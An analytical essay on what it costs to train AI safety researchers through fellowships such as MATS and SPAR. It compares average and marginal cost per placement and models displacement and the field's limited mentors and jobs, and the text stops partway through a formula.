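# The cost of training more AI safety researchers when mentors and jobs are limited

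## What is a placement, and what does it cost?

AI safety research is technical and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting against their developers' intentions. The field is young, and much of its training happens outside university degrees, in short programs run by nonprofits and AI companies. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) audits 17 of these programs, dates the oldest, AI Safety Camp, to 2018, and estimates that at least $70 million has gone into such programs.

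Funders pay for training programs because they want more people working on AI safety, so the natural unit for measuring cost is the placement. A placement is a participant who takes up paid AI safety work after the program. The cost of a placement depends on how much the program spends, how many participants find such work, and whether the funder is asking about placements already made or additional ones.

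### The usual route into the field

Most people begin with a short course or bootcamp that is easy to get into. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, teaches introductory courses on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and on AI governance. ML4Good (2026) runs free eight-day residential bootcamps in Europe, with one track for people with a technical background and another for people going into policy, strategy or operations.

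A first research project often comes next. The largest program at this stage is SPAR, which matches beginners with experienced researchers. Kairos, the nonprofit that runs it, describes it as part-time and remote. Kairos (2026) reported 6,000 applications for the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people.

The next step is the full-time fellowship, a paid research program, usually about three to six months long, in which participants work under a mentor, an experienced researcher who directs their project. MATS, an educational nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London, runs the best documented fellowship. Its autumn 2026 round lasts ten weeks instead of the standard 12. Participants receive a stipend, a computing budget, housing, meals and travel, and their mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, among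 others (MATS, 2026). Participants in the 12-week version can apply for a further six to twelve months of funding, according to MATS's home page. Anthropic runs its own four-month fellowship and has taken more than 200 people since early 2025.

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) sorts several dozen programs into four stages of readiness, from self-study and hackathons up to "frontier" fellowships such as MATS and Anthropic's. Its author admits that the sorting is "somewhat vibes based", and many people do not go through the stages in order. MATS, for example, invites applications from technical researchers with no machine learning experience. Others stay at the same stage for a while. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay assembled profiles of more than 600 participants and alumni of nine fellowships and found that 139 of them (21.5%) had done at least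 one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 did one after.

Fellowship alumni go on to several kinds of work. Pivotal, a research fellowship with 129 alumni over seven rounds, lists some who went to the UK government's AI Security Institute and to DeepMind, some who started doctorates at Oxford, Stanford and elsewhere, and a handful who founded organisations. Some went on to Anthropic's fellowship. MATS says many of its alumni continue their research independently, which normally means living on a grant.

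Much of the money for these programs comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic grantmaker. It has given Kairos $50 million for two years of work and is also a major funder of MATS. Anthropic pays for its own fellowship. AI Safety Camp runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and, according to Thomas-Walters, has never held a grant from a major funder. Because Coefficient Giving's decisions about whether programs should grow affect a good part of the field, an error in its estimate of what growth will buy is expensive.

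### What counts as a placement

"Paid AI safety work" is hard to count. A second fellowship is paid safety research, but the participant will be looking for a job again in four months, so it is unclear whether it counts as a placement. A funded extension at MATS raises the same difficulty, and a doctorate might or might not be about AI safety.

Programs decide such cases differently, and some do not say how. Ryan Kidd, writing on behalf of MATS, says that 80% of people who took part before 2025 "work on AI safety". That figure describes what alumni do now, often years after they left, and excludes the most recent participants. Kairos uses a stricter test. Its staff had an AI agent search for past participants in full-time roles, checked each name by hand, and kept only those at organisations they considered core to AI safety. They counted about 80 people, but Kairos did not publish the total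 number of participants, so a placement rate cannot be calculated. Anthropic reports that over 35% of past participants joined Anthropic to work full-time on safety. It says that many more went to other organisations but gives no number, so 35% is a minimum for its overall placement rate. BlueDot says that a quarter of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but Thomas-Walters could not find a definition of an impactful role.

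These differences in definition change the cost per placement. Suppose a program spends $4 million on 100 people. If 80 of them count as placed, each placement cost $50,000. If a stricter rule excludes second fellowships and doctorates, leaving 50, the same program cost $80,000 per placement. A cost per placement therefore means little unless the definition of a placement is given, and two programs' figures are comparable only if they use comparable definitions.

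Someone who does SPAR, then MATS, and then takes a job can appear as a placement in both programs' figures, so adding those figures together overstates the number of people who entered the field. The cost of the placement is also understated, because MATS's accounts include what MATS spent on that person but not what Kairos spent earlier. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* points out that programs at different career stages are complements, and if the later one depends on the earlier one for its applicants, the field's cost for a placement is the total that both programs spent on the person.

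### From cost per participant to cost per placement

Cost per participant is what a program spends on each person it trains, whether or not that person finds AI safety work. Average cost per placement is total spending divided by the number of placements. If a program spends $40,000 per participant and 80% of participants find AI safety work, then training five people costs $200,000 and leads to four placements, an average of $50,000 per placement.

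The example is close to a real case. Kidd gives the cost of each additional MATS participant as $40,800, and dividing that by his 80% gives $51,000. This estimate covers only one program, which both Kidd and Thomas-Walters regard as unusually open with its data. Only one of the 17 programs in Thomas-Walters's audit published a full cost per outcome. ML4Good, which the audit did not cover, responded to it by publishing its own assessment online, including a cost per outcome.

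The average cost per placement reflects what all placements so far have cost, so it helps in judging whether a program has been worth having at all. A funder considering an expansion proposal needs the marginal cost per placement, which is the extra spending required to obtain one more placement from the present scale.

MATS was supporting 100 people per round when Kidd described plans to expand the summer and winter 2026 rounds to 120 each. Suppose a funder pays for 20 more places in one round at $40,000 each, or $800,000 in all. If the expansion produces 16 more placements, each costs $50,000, the same as before. If it produces only eight, each costs $100,000, but the average cost per placement for the whole round rises only to about $54,500 ($4.8 million for 88 placements). Someone who saw only that average would conclude that expansion had made placements slightly more expensive, when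 the new ones cost twice as much as the old.

Counting how many of the 20 extra people get jobs will also give the wrong answer. If 16 of them do, but half of those 16 take posts that would otherwise have gone to someone among the first 100, total placements rise by only eight. The marginal figure has to come from this change in the total, which is harder to observe than whether those 20 people get jobs, because it requires an estimate of how many people the program would have placed at its old size.

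The next placement need not cost more than the average one. A program that already has an office, an application system and staff can sometimes add people cheaply. Kairos built its early strategy on programs with "low marginal cost per participant", and SPAR has grown fivefold under it. But a low marginal cost per participant covers only training. Kidd's $40,800 is likewise the cost of adding one person to the program. Using it as the cost of one more placement means assuming that the next 20 people will find work at the same rate as earlier participants did, so a funder needs to know whether they will.

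### Placements that add someone to the field

Even a correct marginal figure can include placements that leave the field no larger. Thomas-Walters counts a placement as growth only if the participant would not have entered the field without the program and nobody equally good would have filled the post. Displacement occurs when the second condition fails, so the participant fills a post that another qualified candidate would have filled. A net placement meets both conditions and adds a person to the field's workforce.

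Suppose the 20 extra places do yield 16 more placements. Six of those people would have found AI safety work anyway, and another five took jobs for which the employer had an equally good second choice. That leaves five net placements for $800,000, or $160,000 each, compared with a gross cost of $50,000 per placement. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones for any program. Arb Research has already used this idea, basing its assessment of AI Safety Camp on "net-new researcher production".

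Net placement is a narrow measure, and people who run programs have reason to object to it. In a reply to the audit, Kidd wrote that MATS mainly exists to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it was never meant to be entirely counterfactual. A participant who would have reached the same job a year later without MATS counts as zero net placements, even though the field gains a year of their work. An employer also gains if the participant is better than its second choice. These gains may be large, but they are not the same as an additional researcher, and a funder paying for a bigger workforce should not count them as one.

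### What could run short

How much the marginal cost differs from the average cost depends on the field's absorption capacity, which is the number of newly trained people it can supervise and employ productively in a given period. Thomas-Walters repeats an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. A field that could comfortably take in that many people over five years might be unable to do so in one.

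More funding does not readily increase the number of mentors. At MATS, mentors are volunteers who choose the participants they will work with. Because they are unpaid, the program's cost per participant leaves out their time, so a shortage of mentor time could worsen for a while before it affected the budget. Many mentors work at the organisations that later hire participants, where new junior colleagues also need supervision, so the same few people may be needed both during the fellowship and after it.

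Research managers are staff who support researchers with planning, feedback and project management, but don't have to set the direction of the research. MATS provides them to its participants, and Kairos intends to hire some for SPAR, mainly to help newer or less experienced mentors. A program can recruit research managers with a salary, which it cannot do with volunteer mentors, but only if it can find suitable people who want the job.

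A fellowship has little direct control over how many jobs employers create, although its alumni sometimes create jobs themselves. Kidd says that 10% of MATS's pre-2025 participants founded an AI safety organisation or team, the best known being Apollo Research.

If a program has too few mentors or research managers, it must leave places empty, spend more to fill them properly, or give each participant less attention. If there are too few jobs, training can continue at the same cost per participant, but the placement rate falls or displacement rises. Thomas-Walters says that the case for spending heavily on training assumes that the field lacks people and has room to take them in, and that she has seen no public test of this assumption. She suggests testing it by looking at how long vacancies stay open, how often employers readvertise the same post, how many people apply for each hire, and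 what hiring managers say when a search fails.

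## How much do training programs spend on each participant?

Most public figures on cost come from MATS, and they measure different things. The earliest is on the program's page on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund. MATS wrote there that taking one person through the whole program cost about $35,000, excluding staff time. Its latest round at the time had 60 participants and 15 mentors.

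Kidd later posted lower figures on the same page. MATS calculated afterwards that the 8.5 extra participants Manifund donors paid for in Winter 2023-24 had cost $22,400 each. For Summer 2024, MATS expected each extra participant to cost $24,400. By the time Kidd was raising money for the 2026 rounds, the figure had risen to $40,800.

The $35,000 figure looks like an average across a whole round. The other three are the cost of adding one person to a round that was already going ahead. This probably explains why the first two are lower, even though the $35,000 excludes salaries. MATS rents an office and runs seminars whether it has 55 or 63 participants, so one more adds little beyond a stipend, housing, food, travel and computing. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Drew, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) also reports that mentors were willing to take more people that winter than MATS could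 pay for. A donor could therefore fund another place for $22,400 without MATS having to find another mentor.

These marginal costs are per seat, not per placement. The Manifund donors spent about $190,000 on their 8.5 seats. Each placement cost about $27,000 if seven of those participants went on to AI safety work, and about $63,000 if only three did.

### Estimating the average from total spending

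An average cost per participant should also cover salaries, the office and selecting participants. MATS has not published this figure for recent rounds in its appeals to donors, but grants allow a rough estimate for Winter 2023-24. Open Philanthropy, now named Coefficient Giving, gave $2.64 million to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), MATS's fiscal sponsor until MATS became a separate charity, and $733,000 to AI Safety Support, the nonprofit that paid participants' stipends. The grants total $3.37 million, or about $53,600 for each of the 63 participants, which is more than twice the cost of adding one more participant.

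This could be too high or too low, because the BERI grants don't specify a round and other donors also contributed. People who never reached the main program may also account for part of the gap between $53,600 and $22,400. Neel Nanda, a mentor who works at Google DeepMind, took 30 people into a five-week training phase and kept ten for the research phase. Drew and colleagues report that 24 of his trainees received a $4,800 stipend.

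Using MATS's 2024 tax return alone gives too low a figure. The copy on Siviq, a website that reproduces charities' filings, shows expenses of $2.93 million, including $1.28 million for salaries and benefits, and no grants to individuals. The stipends appear to be missing because AI Safety Support, another nonprofit, was paying them. For the Summer 2024 and Winter 2024-25 rounds, Open Philanthropy gave $3.38 million to MATS itself (*MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*) and $2.38 million, about 41% of its funding for those rounds, to AI Safety Support (*AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*). It had also split its funding for the third round, giving $2.05 million to BERI and $1.54 million to AI Safety Support.

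The best starting point for estimating MATS's spending per participant in 2025 is its income. Its *Financial Transparency* lists cash donations that add up to $20.9 million, of which $20.0 million came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of Coefficient Giving's money. The total is roughly $104,000 for each of about 200 participants a year.

Programs do not always spend donations in the year they receive them. In 2024 MATS took in $6.3 million and spent less than half of it. Its largest donation of 2025, $11.8 million in July, was half of a two-year Coefficient Giving grant reportedly worth $23.6 million. Some of the July donation may have paid for rounds in 2026.

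Adding up what a participant receives gives a lower estimate. For Summer 2026, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. That leaves $13,800 of Kidd's $40,800 for 12 weeks of housing, meals, travel and support, so the $40,800 probably covers only the main program. About 75% of participants continue into an extension of six to twelve months. If the extension pays the same $5,000 a month, stipends alone add an average of $22,500 to $45,000 for each person MATS admits. With six-month extensions, the total is about $63,000 per person, excluding computing during the extension and most of the cost of running the organisation.

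A reasonable range for 2025 is therefore $63,000 to $104,000 per participant. The figure could be higher if MATS also spent reserves from 2024, or if it had fewer than 200 participants that year. At Kidd's 80% placement rate, the average cost per placement is about $79,000 to $131,000, compared with the $51,000 implied by the cost of an extra seat.

Funders may be asked to pay for the extension separately. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* lists $660,000 in December 2024 for the research projects of the Winter 2024-25 round, and its *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)* lists another $2.32 million three months later to extend them. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension*, a copy of the funder's records, lists a smaller grant of $709,567 for up to ten mentors and participants to continue their research, or about $71,000 or more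 each. A funder who budgets $40,800 for an extra participant may later have to choose between paying much more and ending the person's research after 12 weeks.

### Why the cost of a seat has risen

The cost of adding one more participant to MATS rose by two thirds between Summer 2024 and the 2026 appeal. MATS may be giving each participant more, in which case a funder could in principle still buy the old level of support for about the old price. Or the same support may cost more because suitable people or places for them have become scarce, in which case the next expansion is likely to cost even more per participant. Changes in stipends and computing allowances help distinguish between these explanations.

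| MATS round | Length of main program | Stipend per month | Computing allowance per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 8 weeks | $6,400 ($40 an hour) | No comparable figure |
| Winter 2023-24 | 10 weeks | $4,800 ($30 an hour) | MATS reimbursed costs |
| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 | $8,000 |
| Winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 | Up to $8,000, or $16,000 on technical tracks |

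The monthly figures for Summer 2023 and Summer 2026 are conversions that assume four 40-hour weeks a month, as Drew and colleagues did when converting the $30 rate. A later MATS report gives the Summer 2023 stipend as $4,800 a month, which equals $30 an hour. The $40 hourly rate is more likely to be right, since Drew and colleagues explain why MATS and AI Safety Support cut it.

MATS cut the stipend because a survey of past participants suggested that it was higher than it needed to be. The average respondent would have come for $2,160 a month, and 35% would have come for nothing. The new rate would have been enough for 85% of them, and the saving allowed MATS to accept about 18 more people. Drew and colleagues admit that the survey could not reach anyone who had turned the program down over money. The respondents also already knew how useful MATS had been to them. Even so, their answers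 give little support to the idea that a shortage of willing participants was driving up the cost in 2023.

MATS announced a Winter 2027 stipend 28% higher than the autumn one, but that only matches the Summer 2023 rate, before adjusting for inflation. The amounts alone don't show whether MATS is restoring an older level of generosity or competing harder with employers and other paid fellowships for the same people. If it is competing harder, part of the increase is a sign that those people are scarce.

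Support for computing has more clearly become more generous. MATS doubled the monthly allowance between the summer and autumn rounds of 2026, and the maximum for technical participants doubles again in Winter 2027. Earlier increases in computing spending could also explain much of the rise from $24,400 to $40,800. If Summer 2024 participants received the Winter 2023-24 stipend for ten weeks, they got about $12,000, so the $15,000 stipend in Summer 2026 explains about $3,000 of the $16,400 increase. The $12,000 computing allowance could explain most of the rest, depending on how much computing the 2024 figure already included. Two more weeks of food and housing would also account for some of it.

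A participant who runs experiments on recent AI models may need a large computing budget to produce work that an employer would take seriously, so cutting the allowance to its old level might lower the chance of a placement. Even so, the extra money would be paying for a more expensive kind of research, and the increase would be little evidence of whether good participants had become harder to find.

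Kidd's $40,800 is probably too low for the next round. A technical participant in Winter 2027 can receive a $19,200 stipend and up to $48,000 for computing, for a total of up to $67,200 before housing, meals and travel. Actual cash spending should be lower, because not everyone will use the full allowance and companies donate some of the computing. MATS values a March 2026 donation from OpenAI at $120,000 and a November 2025 donation from Google at $100,000. A funder could check whether expansion is getting more expensive by asking MATS to price the same package, with the same number of weeks and amount of computing, in two different years.

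### What other programs cost

Comparisons with other programs are less precise, because calculating the cost per participant from a grant requires knowing how many people it paid for. Open Philanthropy gave $2.34 million for the 2025 fellowships at ERA, a paid, in-person program. At the estimated costs per participant for MATS, that would pay for 22 to 37 people. If ERA trained more than 37 people with the grant and had no other large source of income, it spent less per participant than MATS.

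ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches machine learning engineering to people who want technical jobs in alignment. Open Philanthropy gave it £845,790, or about $1.04 million, in a grant that Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* dates to January 2025. The amount per person depends heavily on headcount: it would be about $20,700 for a hypothetical 50 participants and about $10,400 for 100. A low figure would also need careful interpretation, because ARENA teaches skills and does not offer months of supervised research.

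Kairos's two-year, $50 million grant sets a loose upper limit on its spending per participant. If the whole grant went to four rounds of SPAR with 500 people each, Kairos would spend $25,000 per person. The real figure should be well below that, because Kairos has other uses for the money and the rounds are growing.

AI Safety Camp is cheaper still. Its whole budget in an expensive year, $300,000, would pay for three to five participants at MATS.

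Much of this difference comes from what the programs provide. An applicant who writes as yeedrag tried seven programs and recorded what each offered. SPAR is online and unpaid. MARS, another mentored research program, is also unpaid and meets in person only for its first two weeks, in Cambridge. MATS, ERA, LASR Labs in London and the Astra fellowship in Berkeley are in person and pay participants. SPAR is therefore not a cheaper substitute for MATS for someone who needs an income and wants to work full-time for three months, and a funder should not expect the same placement rate from each.

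Shared facilities can make a program look cheaper than it is. Open Philanthropy gave $1.65 million in general support to the London Initiative for Safe AI, which runs an office for AI safety researchers. If a program pays less than the full cost of its participants' desks there, the grant covers the difference, which won't appear in the program's own accounts. Programs can save money by not duplicating work. For example, Astra accepts the coding test scores and references that applicants have already submitted to MATS.

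### Costs that budgets leave out

The largest omission is probably mentors' time. In the Winter 2023-24 round, participants reported that their mentors spent an average of three hours a week communicating with them, with a median of two. Over the ten-week research phase, the average comes to 30 hours per participant and about 1,900 hours for the whole round, which is close to a year of full-time work by one person. Group meetings may inflate this total, since every participant in a meeting could count the same hour. But the total leaves out time that mentors spent choosing participants or reading drafts on their own.

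At an illustrative rate of $200 an hour, 30 hours of mentor time are worth $6,000, about a quarter of what MATS then expected an extra seat to cost. What mentors would otherwise have done with that time matters more than its dollar value. When Drew and colleagues asked them about taking on one more participant, 95% said they would have taken the time from their own projects. Mentors also benefit, because participants help with their research and some later become their colleagues. Nanda says that MATS let him mentor many more people than he would have managed alone. These benefits make up for some of the lost time, but the net loss could still be considerable for an experienced researcher with a promising project.

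MATS also relies on training that others have paid for. In Winter 2023-24 it told applicants that the ideal candidate would have postgraduate-level technical research experience and know as much about AI safety as someone who had completed an introductory alignment course. More than a quarter of the participants had a doctorate or were studying for one. Universities and governments paid for much of that education, but most of these people would have studied anyway, so it would be unreasonable to count all of it as a cost of AI safety training. But if MATS needs more qualified applicants to grow, somebody may also have to pay for more places on BlueDot's courses and SPAR.

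Participants also give up other income. Many said that without MATS they would have spent that winter working in technical jobs outside AI safety. A software engineer who leaves such a job for a stipend of $5,000 a month may take a pay cut. This lost income does not appear in the program's accounts, but it affects who can afford to take part.

Applicants also spend time applying, including those a program rejects. MATS says that an application for Autumn 2026 takes one to two hours. Yeedrag spent 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to an earlier round: four on the general form, 13 on questions set by particular mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. This is one person's log, and someone who applied to fewer mentors or left the process earlier would have spent much less.

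Yeedrag had heard that MATS accepted 8% of applicants in that round, which would mean 12.5 applicants for every place. Filling one place would then take 25 hours of applicants' time if each spent two hours, or 275 if each spent 22. The same people often apply to several programs. Yeedrag spent about 60 hours on all seven and received offers from SPAR, ERA and Astra. Some of this effort was useful, because answers written for MATS could be reused in other applications and ERA's interview questions made yeedrag think harder about AI safety. But as more people compete for each place, the hours spent on unsuccessful applications increase, even if a program's reported cost per participant stays the same.

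## Why can the next placement cost far more than the average one?

Suppose a program spends C(N) to train N people and places P(N) of them. Its average cost per placement is C/P. If training a few more people raises spending by ΔC and placements by ΔP, each additional placement costs ΔC/ΔP. For a very small expansion, this ratio approaches C′(N)/P′(N), where C′ is the cost of one more participant and P′ is the number of placements that participant adds, usually less than one.

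Dividing the marginal cost by the average cost shows where a gap between them can come from:

marginal cost ÷ average cost = (N·C′/C) ÷ (N·P′/P)

When the program trains 1% more people, spending rises by N·C′/C percent and placements rise by N·P′/P percent. If both rise by 1%, the next placement costs the same as the average one. If spending rises by 1% but placements rise by only 0.1%, the next placement costs ten times the average.

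GiveWell, a charity evaluator, calls this the question of "room for more funding", meaning what an additional donation results in, as distinct from how the recipient charity officially uses the money.

Funders do not always calculate marginal cost. Grantmaker Melanie Basnak says that detailed marginal analysis has not been a top priority for her team, partly because the team often supplies 70–100% of a newer grantee's budget. That is a weak reason to skip the analysis when a grantee wants to expand, because growing from 100 participants to 120 costs the same no matter who paid for the first 100. Basnak also believes that most of her grantees can absorb more money, but that assumption is in doubt for AI safety training.

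### Fixed costs and step costs

Suppose a program spends $2 million a year on its office, leadership and application system, however many people it trains, and another $40,000 on each participant. If it trains 100 people and 80 of them find AI safety work, it spends $6 million in total, an average of $75,000 per placement. The $40,000 and the 80% placement rate are close to what Kidd reports for MATS, but the $2 million is invented.

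The program has already paid its fixed costs, so the next participant adds only $40,000 in spending. If new participants find work at the same 80% rate, the next placement costs $50,000, a third less than the average. In the formula's terms, training 1% more people raises placements by 1% but spending by only 0.67%.

Some costs stay flat for a while and then jump. For example, a program usually has to hire a whole research manager. MATS expanded its research management team in London to two full-time staff, and a program of that size can't hire a small fraction of a manager for each new participant. Suppose the illustrative program's research managers are fully occupied at 100 participants, and another manager costs $100,000 and can support 20 more. The 101st participant then costs $140,000, and the next 19 cost $40,000 each. The average for all 20 is $45,000 per participant, or $56,250 per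 placement. If the program hires the manager but adds only five participants, those five cost $75,000 per placement.

Adding a whole round is a larger step, which MATS took in 2026 when it moved from two fellowships a year to three. A funder considering a new round needs its full price and a realistic estimate of how many seats the program can fill, since an estimate based on the price of one seat could be far too high or far too low.

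*Returns functions and funding gaps*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the way money arrives can matter as much as the amount. According to the post, an organisation that expects a large sum can take more risks, while one that receives small, unexpected sums will probably spend each on its least cost-effective activity. The illustrative program could use a promised $900,000 to hire the manager and fill all 20 seats, but it might never hire anyone if the same total came as nine surprise gifts of $100,000.

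### What the program sees and what the field gains

Without the extra manager, the program would train 20 more people for $0.8 million and place 16 of them, at a cost of $50,000 per placement. Its average would fall from $75,000 to about $70,800, because it would have spent $6.8 million on 96 placements. A reader of its annual report would conclude that growth had made the program more efficient.

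Suppose, though, that nine in ten of those 16 people displaced other candidates. The field gains 1.6 people for $0.8 million, or $500,000 each. All of the program's figures are still correct. The people who missed out came from other fellowships, doctoral programs or ordinary technical jobs, so they do not appear in its records. If d is the share of new placements that displace someone,

cost per person added to the field = program's marginal cost ÷ (1 − d)

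With a program cost of $50,000, each additional person in the field costs $100,000 when displacement (d) is 50%, $250,000 when it is 80%, and $1 million when it is 95%. Small errors in d matter most when d is high. For example, mistaking 90% for 80% halves the apparent cost. If the number of jobs is fixed and employers would have filled them all anyway, d is 100% and more spending on training adds no one. The gain is smaller still if some participants would have entered the field without the program.

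d has to reflect where everyone eventually ends up. A candidate who loses a post to a fellowship alumnus may take another AI safety job that would otherwise have stayed vacant, so the field still gains a person. If that candidate instead beats a third person to a job, d also depends on what the third person does. A program cannot trace these effects by following its own alumni. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) reports a French trial of help for young job seekers in which participants' gains came partly at other job seekers' expense, leaving very little net benefit.

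### When one input runs out

Two simple models show how displacement could become so high. In both, N and P now refer to the whole field. N is the number of people who have finished training and are looking for AI safety work, and P is the number who find it in a given period.

The weakest-link model treats hiring like assembling a product from parts that cannot replace one another. Placements equal the smallest of three numbers:

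P = min(Q, S, V)

Q is the number of qualified trainees, S is the number of newcomers experienced staff have time to supervise, and V is the number of openings. Each placement requires both an opening and a supervisor.

Suppose 100 people finish training and 80 are qualified, while the field has 88 supervised places and 95 openings. All 80 find work. Training another 20 people to the same standard raises the number qualified to 96, but only 88 can be placed because there are no more supervised places. The first ten extra trainees add eight placements at $50,000 each, and the other ten add none. Each new placement therefore costs $100,000 on average across the expansion, and spending more on training alone would add no further placements.

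Eight qualified people are now without work. If $200,000 pays for a research manager who frees up enough senior staff time to supervise eight newcomers, placements rise from 88 to 95, because there are only 95 openings. Each of the seven added placements costs about $28,600. The cost is this low only because someone else has already paid to train the people who were waiting. A second research manager would add no placements until employers created more jobs.

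Some evidence supports treating supervision and openings as separate limits. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that, even when an organisation has money, each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality falls. Some larger organisations instead had room for more people but no permission to increase headcount. The report synthesises impressions and gives no figures for either limit.

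Because employers differ in this way, field-wide totals can also overstate the number of possible placements. Suppose one employer has ten supervised places and five openings, and another has five supervised places and ten openings. Together they have 15 of each, but each placement requires both at the same employer, so each employer can hire only five people and the total is ten.

The weakest-link model assumes that every qualified person finds every suitable job immediately, but real hiring is slower. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who lead organisations or work on recruitment. Interviewees described one post that attracted 670 applications, and posts that stayed open for months despite hundreds of applicants. The model can explain these long vacancies if few applicants are qualified or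 nobody has time to supervise them, but not if suitable people are failing to find jobs where supervision is available.

It also assumes that having more of one input cannot make up for a shortage of another. In practice, more independent researchers need less supervision, so a program might increase placements by training its existing participants for longer rather than training more people.

### When more candidates compete for the same openings

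Labour economists usually allow for slow and imperfect hiring with a matching function, a formula for the number of hires that result from a given number of job seekers and vacancies. A common version is

P = A·N^a·V^(1−a)

V now counts only openings that come with enough supervision. A measures how efficiently people are matched with jobs. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, is the percentage by which placements rise when 1% more people look for work and the number of openings stays fixed.

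Suppose training costs c per person and there are no fixed costs, so C = cN. The average cost per placement is cN/P. One more trainee costs c and adds

P′ = a·A·N^(a−1)·V^(1−a) = a·P/N

placements. The marginal cost is therefore

c ÷ (a·P/N) = (cN/P) ÷ a

which is the average cost divided by a. With training at $40,000 and 80 placements from 100 trainees, the average is $50,000. If a is 0.5, the next placement costs $100,000. If a is 0.1, it costs $500,000. An expansion of 20 people costs slightly more per placement than this, about $105,000 and $544,000 respectively, because each new trainee adds a little less than the one before.

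The same algebra gives the displacement rate. A new trainee who is as good as the others finds work with probability P/N, but total placements rise by only a·P/N, so a share 1 − a of the trainee's chance of a job comes at the expense of other candidates. In the matching model, the nine-in-ten displacement in the example above corresponds to an a of 0.1.

A single program would struggle to notice this. Suppose 1,000 trained people are competing for work across the field, 800 of them find it, and a is 0.1. If one program trains 20 more people, total placements rise by about 1.6, and the placement rate for everyone, including that program's participants, falls from 80% to 78.6%. A program with 120 participants would then expect 94 placements instead of 96, a difference that could easily be chance. Because the loss is spread across all programs, each can expand and still report a high placement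 rate while together they add very few people to the field.

How low a might be in AI safety is therefore crucial. *Looking into the Black Box* (Petrongolo and Pissarides, 2001) provides the best evidence from elsewhere. It surveys dozens of estimates, mostly for national labour markets, and puts the plausible range at 0.5 to 0.7. Its tables include an estimate of 0.12 for Spain, but that estimate is statistically weak and most of the others are much higher.

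If AI safety hiring resembled those markets, the next placement would not cost far more than the average one. Fixed costs lower the marginal cost relative to the average, and competition for jobs raises it. In the worked example, which has $2 million of fixed costs, the two effects cancel out when a is two thirds. The next placement would cost about $71,000 if a were 0.7 and $100,000 if it were 0.5, against an average of $75,000. It would cost several times the average only if a were much lower or an input had run out.

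AI safety may well differ from a national labour market. Someone who cannot find work as an accountant can look for many other jobs, and those vacancies all count towards the national total. Trained AI safety researchers compete for a small number of specialised posts, many of which require experience. These differences are reasons to expect a lower a in AI safety, but we cannot use them to estimate how low it is.

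The formula is also an approximation. It fits the data well, but Petrongolo and Pissarides found no convincing theoretical reason for a matching function to take this form. It assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling both trainees and openings doubles placements. Most but not all of the studies they reviewed support this. The formula also assumes that *a* stays the same however crowded the market becomes. Bernstein, Richter and Throckmorton, in *The Matching Function and Nonlinear Business Cycles*, consider this unlikely in practice.

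Treating a as constant can even give impossible answers. If a is 0.5 and the field has 85 openings, the calculated number of placements when trainees increase from 100 to 120 is 87.6, which is more than the number of jobs. As trainees outnumber openings by a wider margin, a should fall towards zero, where the field behaves as it does in the weakest-link model. An estimate of a based on the field's past could therefore overstate how many placements a large expansion would produce.

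### When openings grow too

The gap closes if the number of openings grows in proportion to the number of trainees. Let V = kN, so that there are always k openings per trainee. Then

P = A·N^a·(kN)^(1−a) = A·k^(1−a)·N

Placements are now a fixed fraction of trainees, so 1% more trainees means 1% more placements. The marginal cost therefore equals the average cost, whatever the value of a.

Partial growth helps a great deal. If 1% more trainees lead to e% more openings, the marginal cost is the average cost divided by a + (1 − a)e. For an average cost of $50,000, this gives the following costs per additional placement:

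| Extra openings caused by 10% more trainees | a = 0.5 | a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| 2.5% | $80,000 | $154,000 |
| 5% | $67,000 | $91,000 |
| 10% | $50,000 | $50,000 |

If a is 0.1, an increase in openings half as large as the increase in trainees removes more than 90% of the gap between the cost of the next placement and the average cost. Training can increase openings when alumni found organisations that hire others, as happened with Timaeus. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, Timaeus later merged with another organisation and won a $160 million grant.

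This works only if the extra trainees cause the extra openings. Suppose trainees and jobs both double because donors have become more worried about AI, and the placement rate stays at 80%. Those jobs would have appeared anyway, so training one more person still costs the average divided by a. A steady placement rate during rapid growth is therefore compatible with heavy displacement and doesn't prove that the field can absorb more people.

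The table also leaves out the cost of the new jobs. If the funder paying for training must also pay the new employees' salaries, enlarging the workforce costs more than any figure in the table.

### Where the next dollar goes furthest

In the weakest-link model, a funder gets the most placements by spending on the input that currently limits them, and stopping when another input becomes the limit. The limiting input may differ between programs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of published evidence on hiring, reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. If this is because too few applicants meet their standard, finding or preparing better applicants might help those programs, but adding seats would not.

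MATS, by contrast, seems to have run out of places before it ran out of acceptable applicants. Its analysis, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, shows that mentors ranked 189 of the 2,203 applicants for Summer 2026 as people they might take. MATS offered places to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list, though mentors may have ranked some of those 63 only as reserves. More places at MATS could produce more trained people, but whether they produced more placements would still depend on supervision and openings at employers.

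The matching model rarely gives such a clear-cut answer, because both trainees and openings always add something. The comparison depends on their prices. One more opening adds (1 − a)·P/V placements, so if an opening costs k to fund, the cost of a placement obtained by creating jobs is

kV ÷ ((1 − a)·P)

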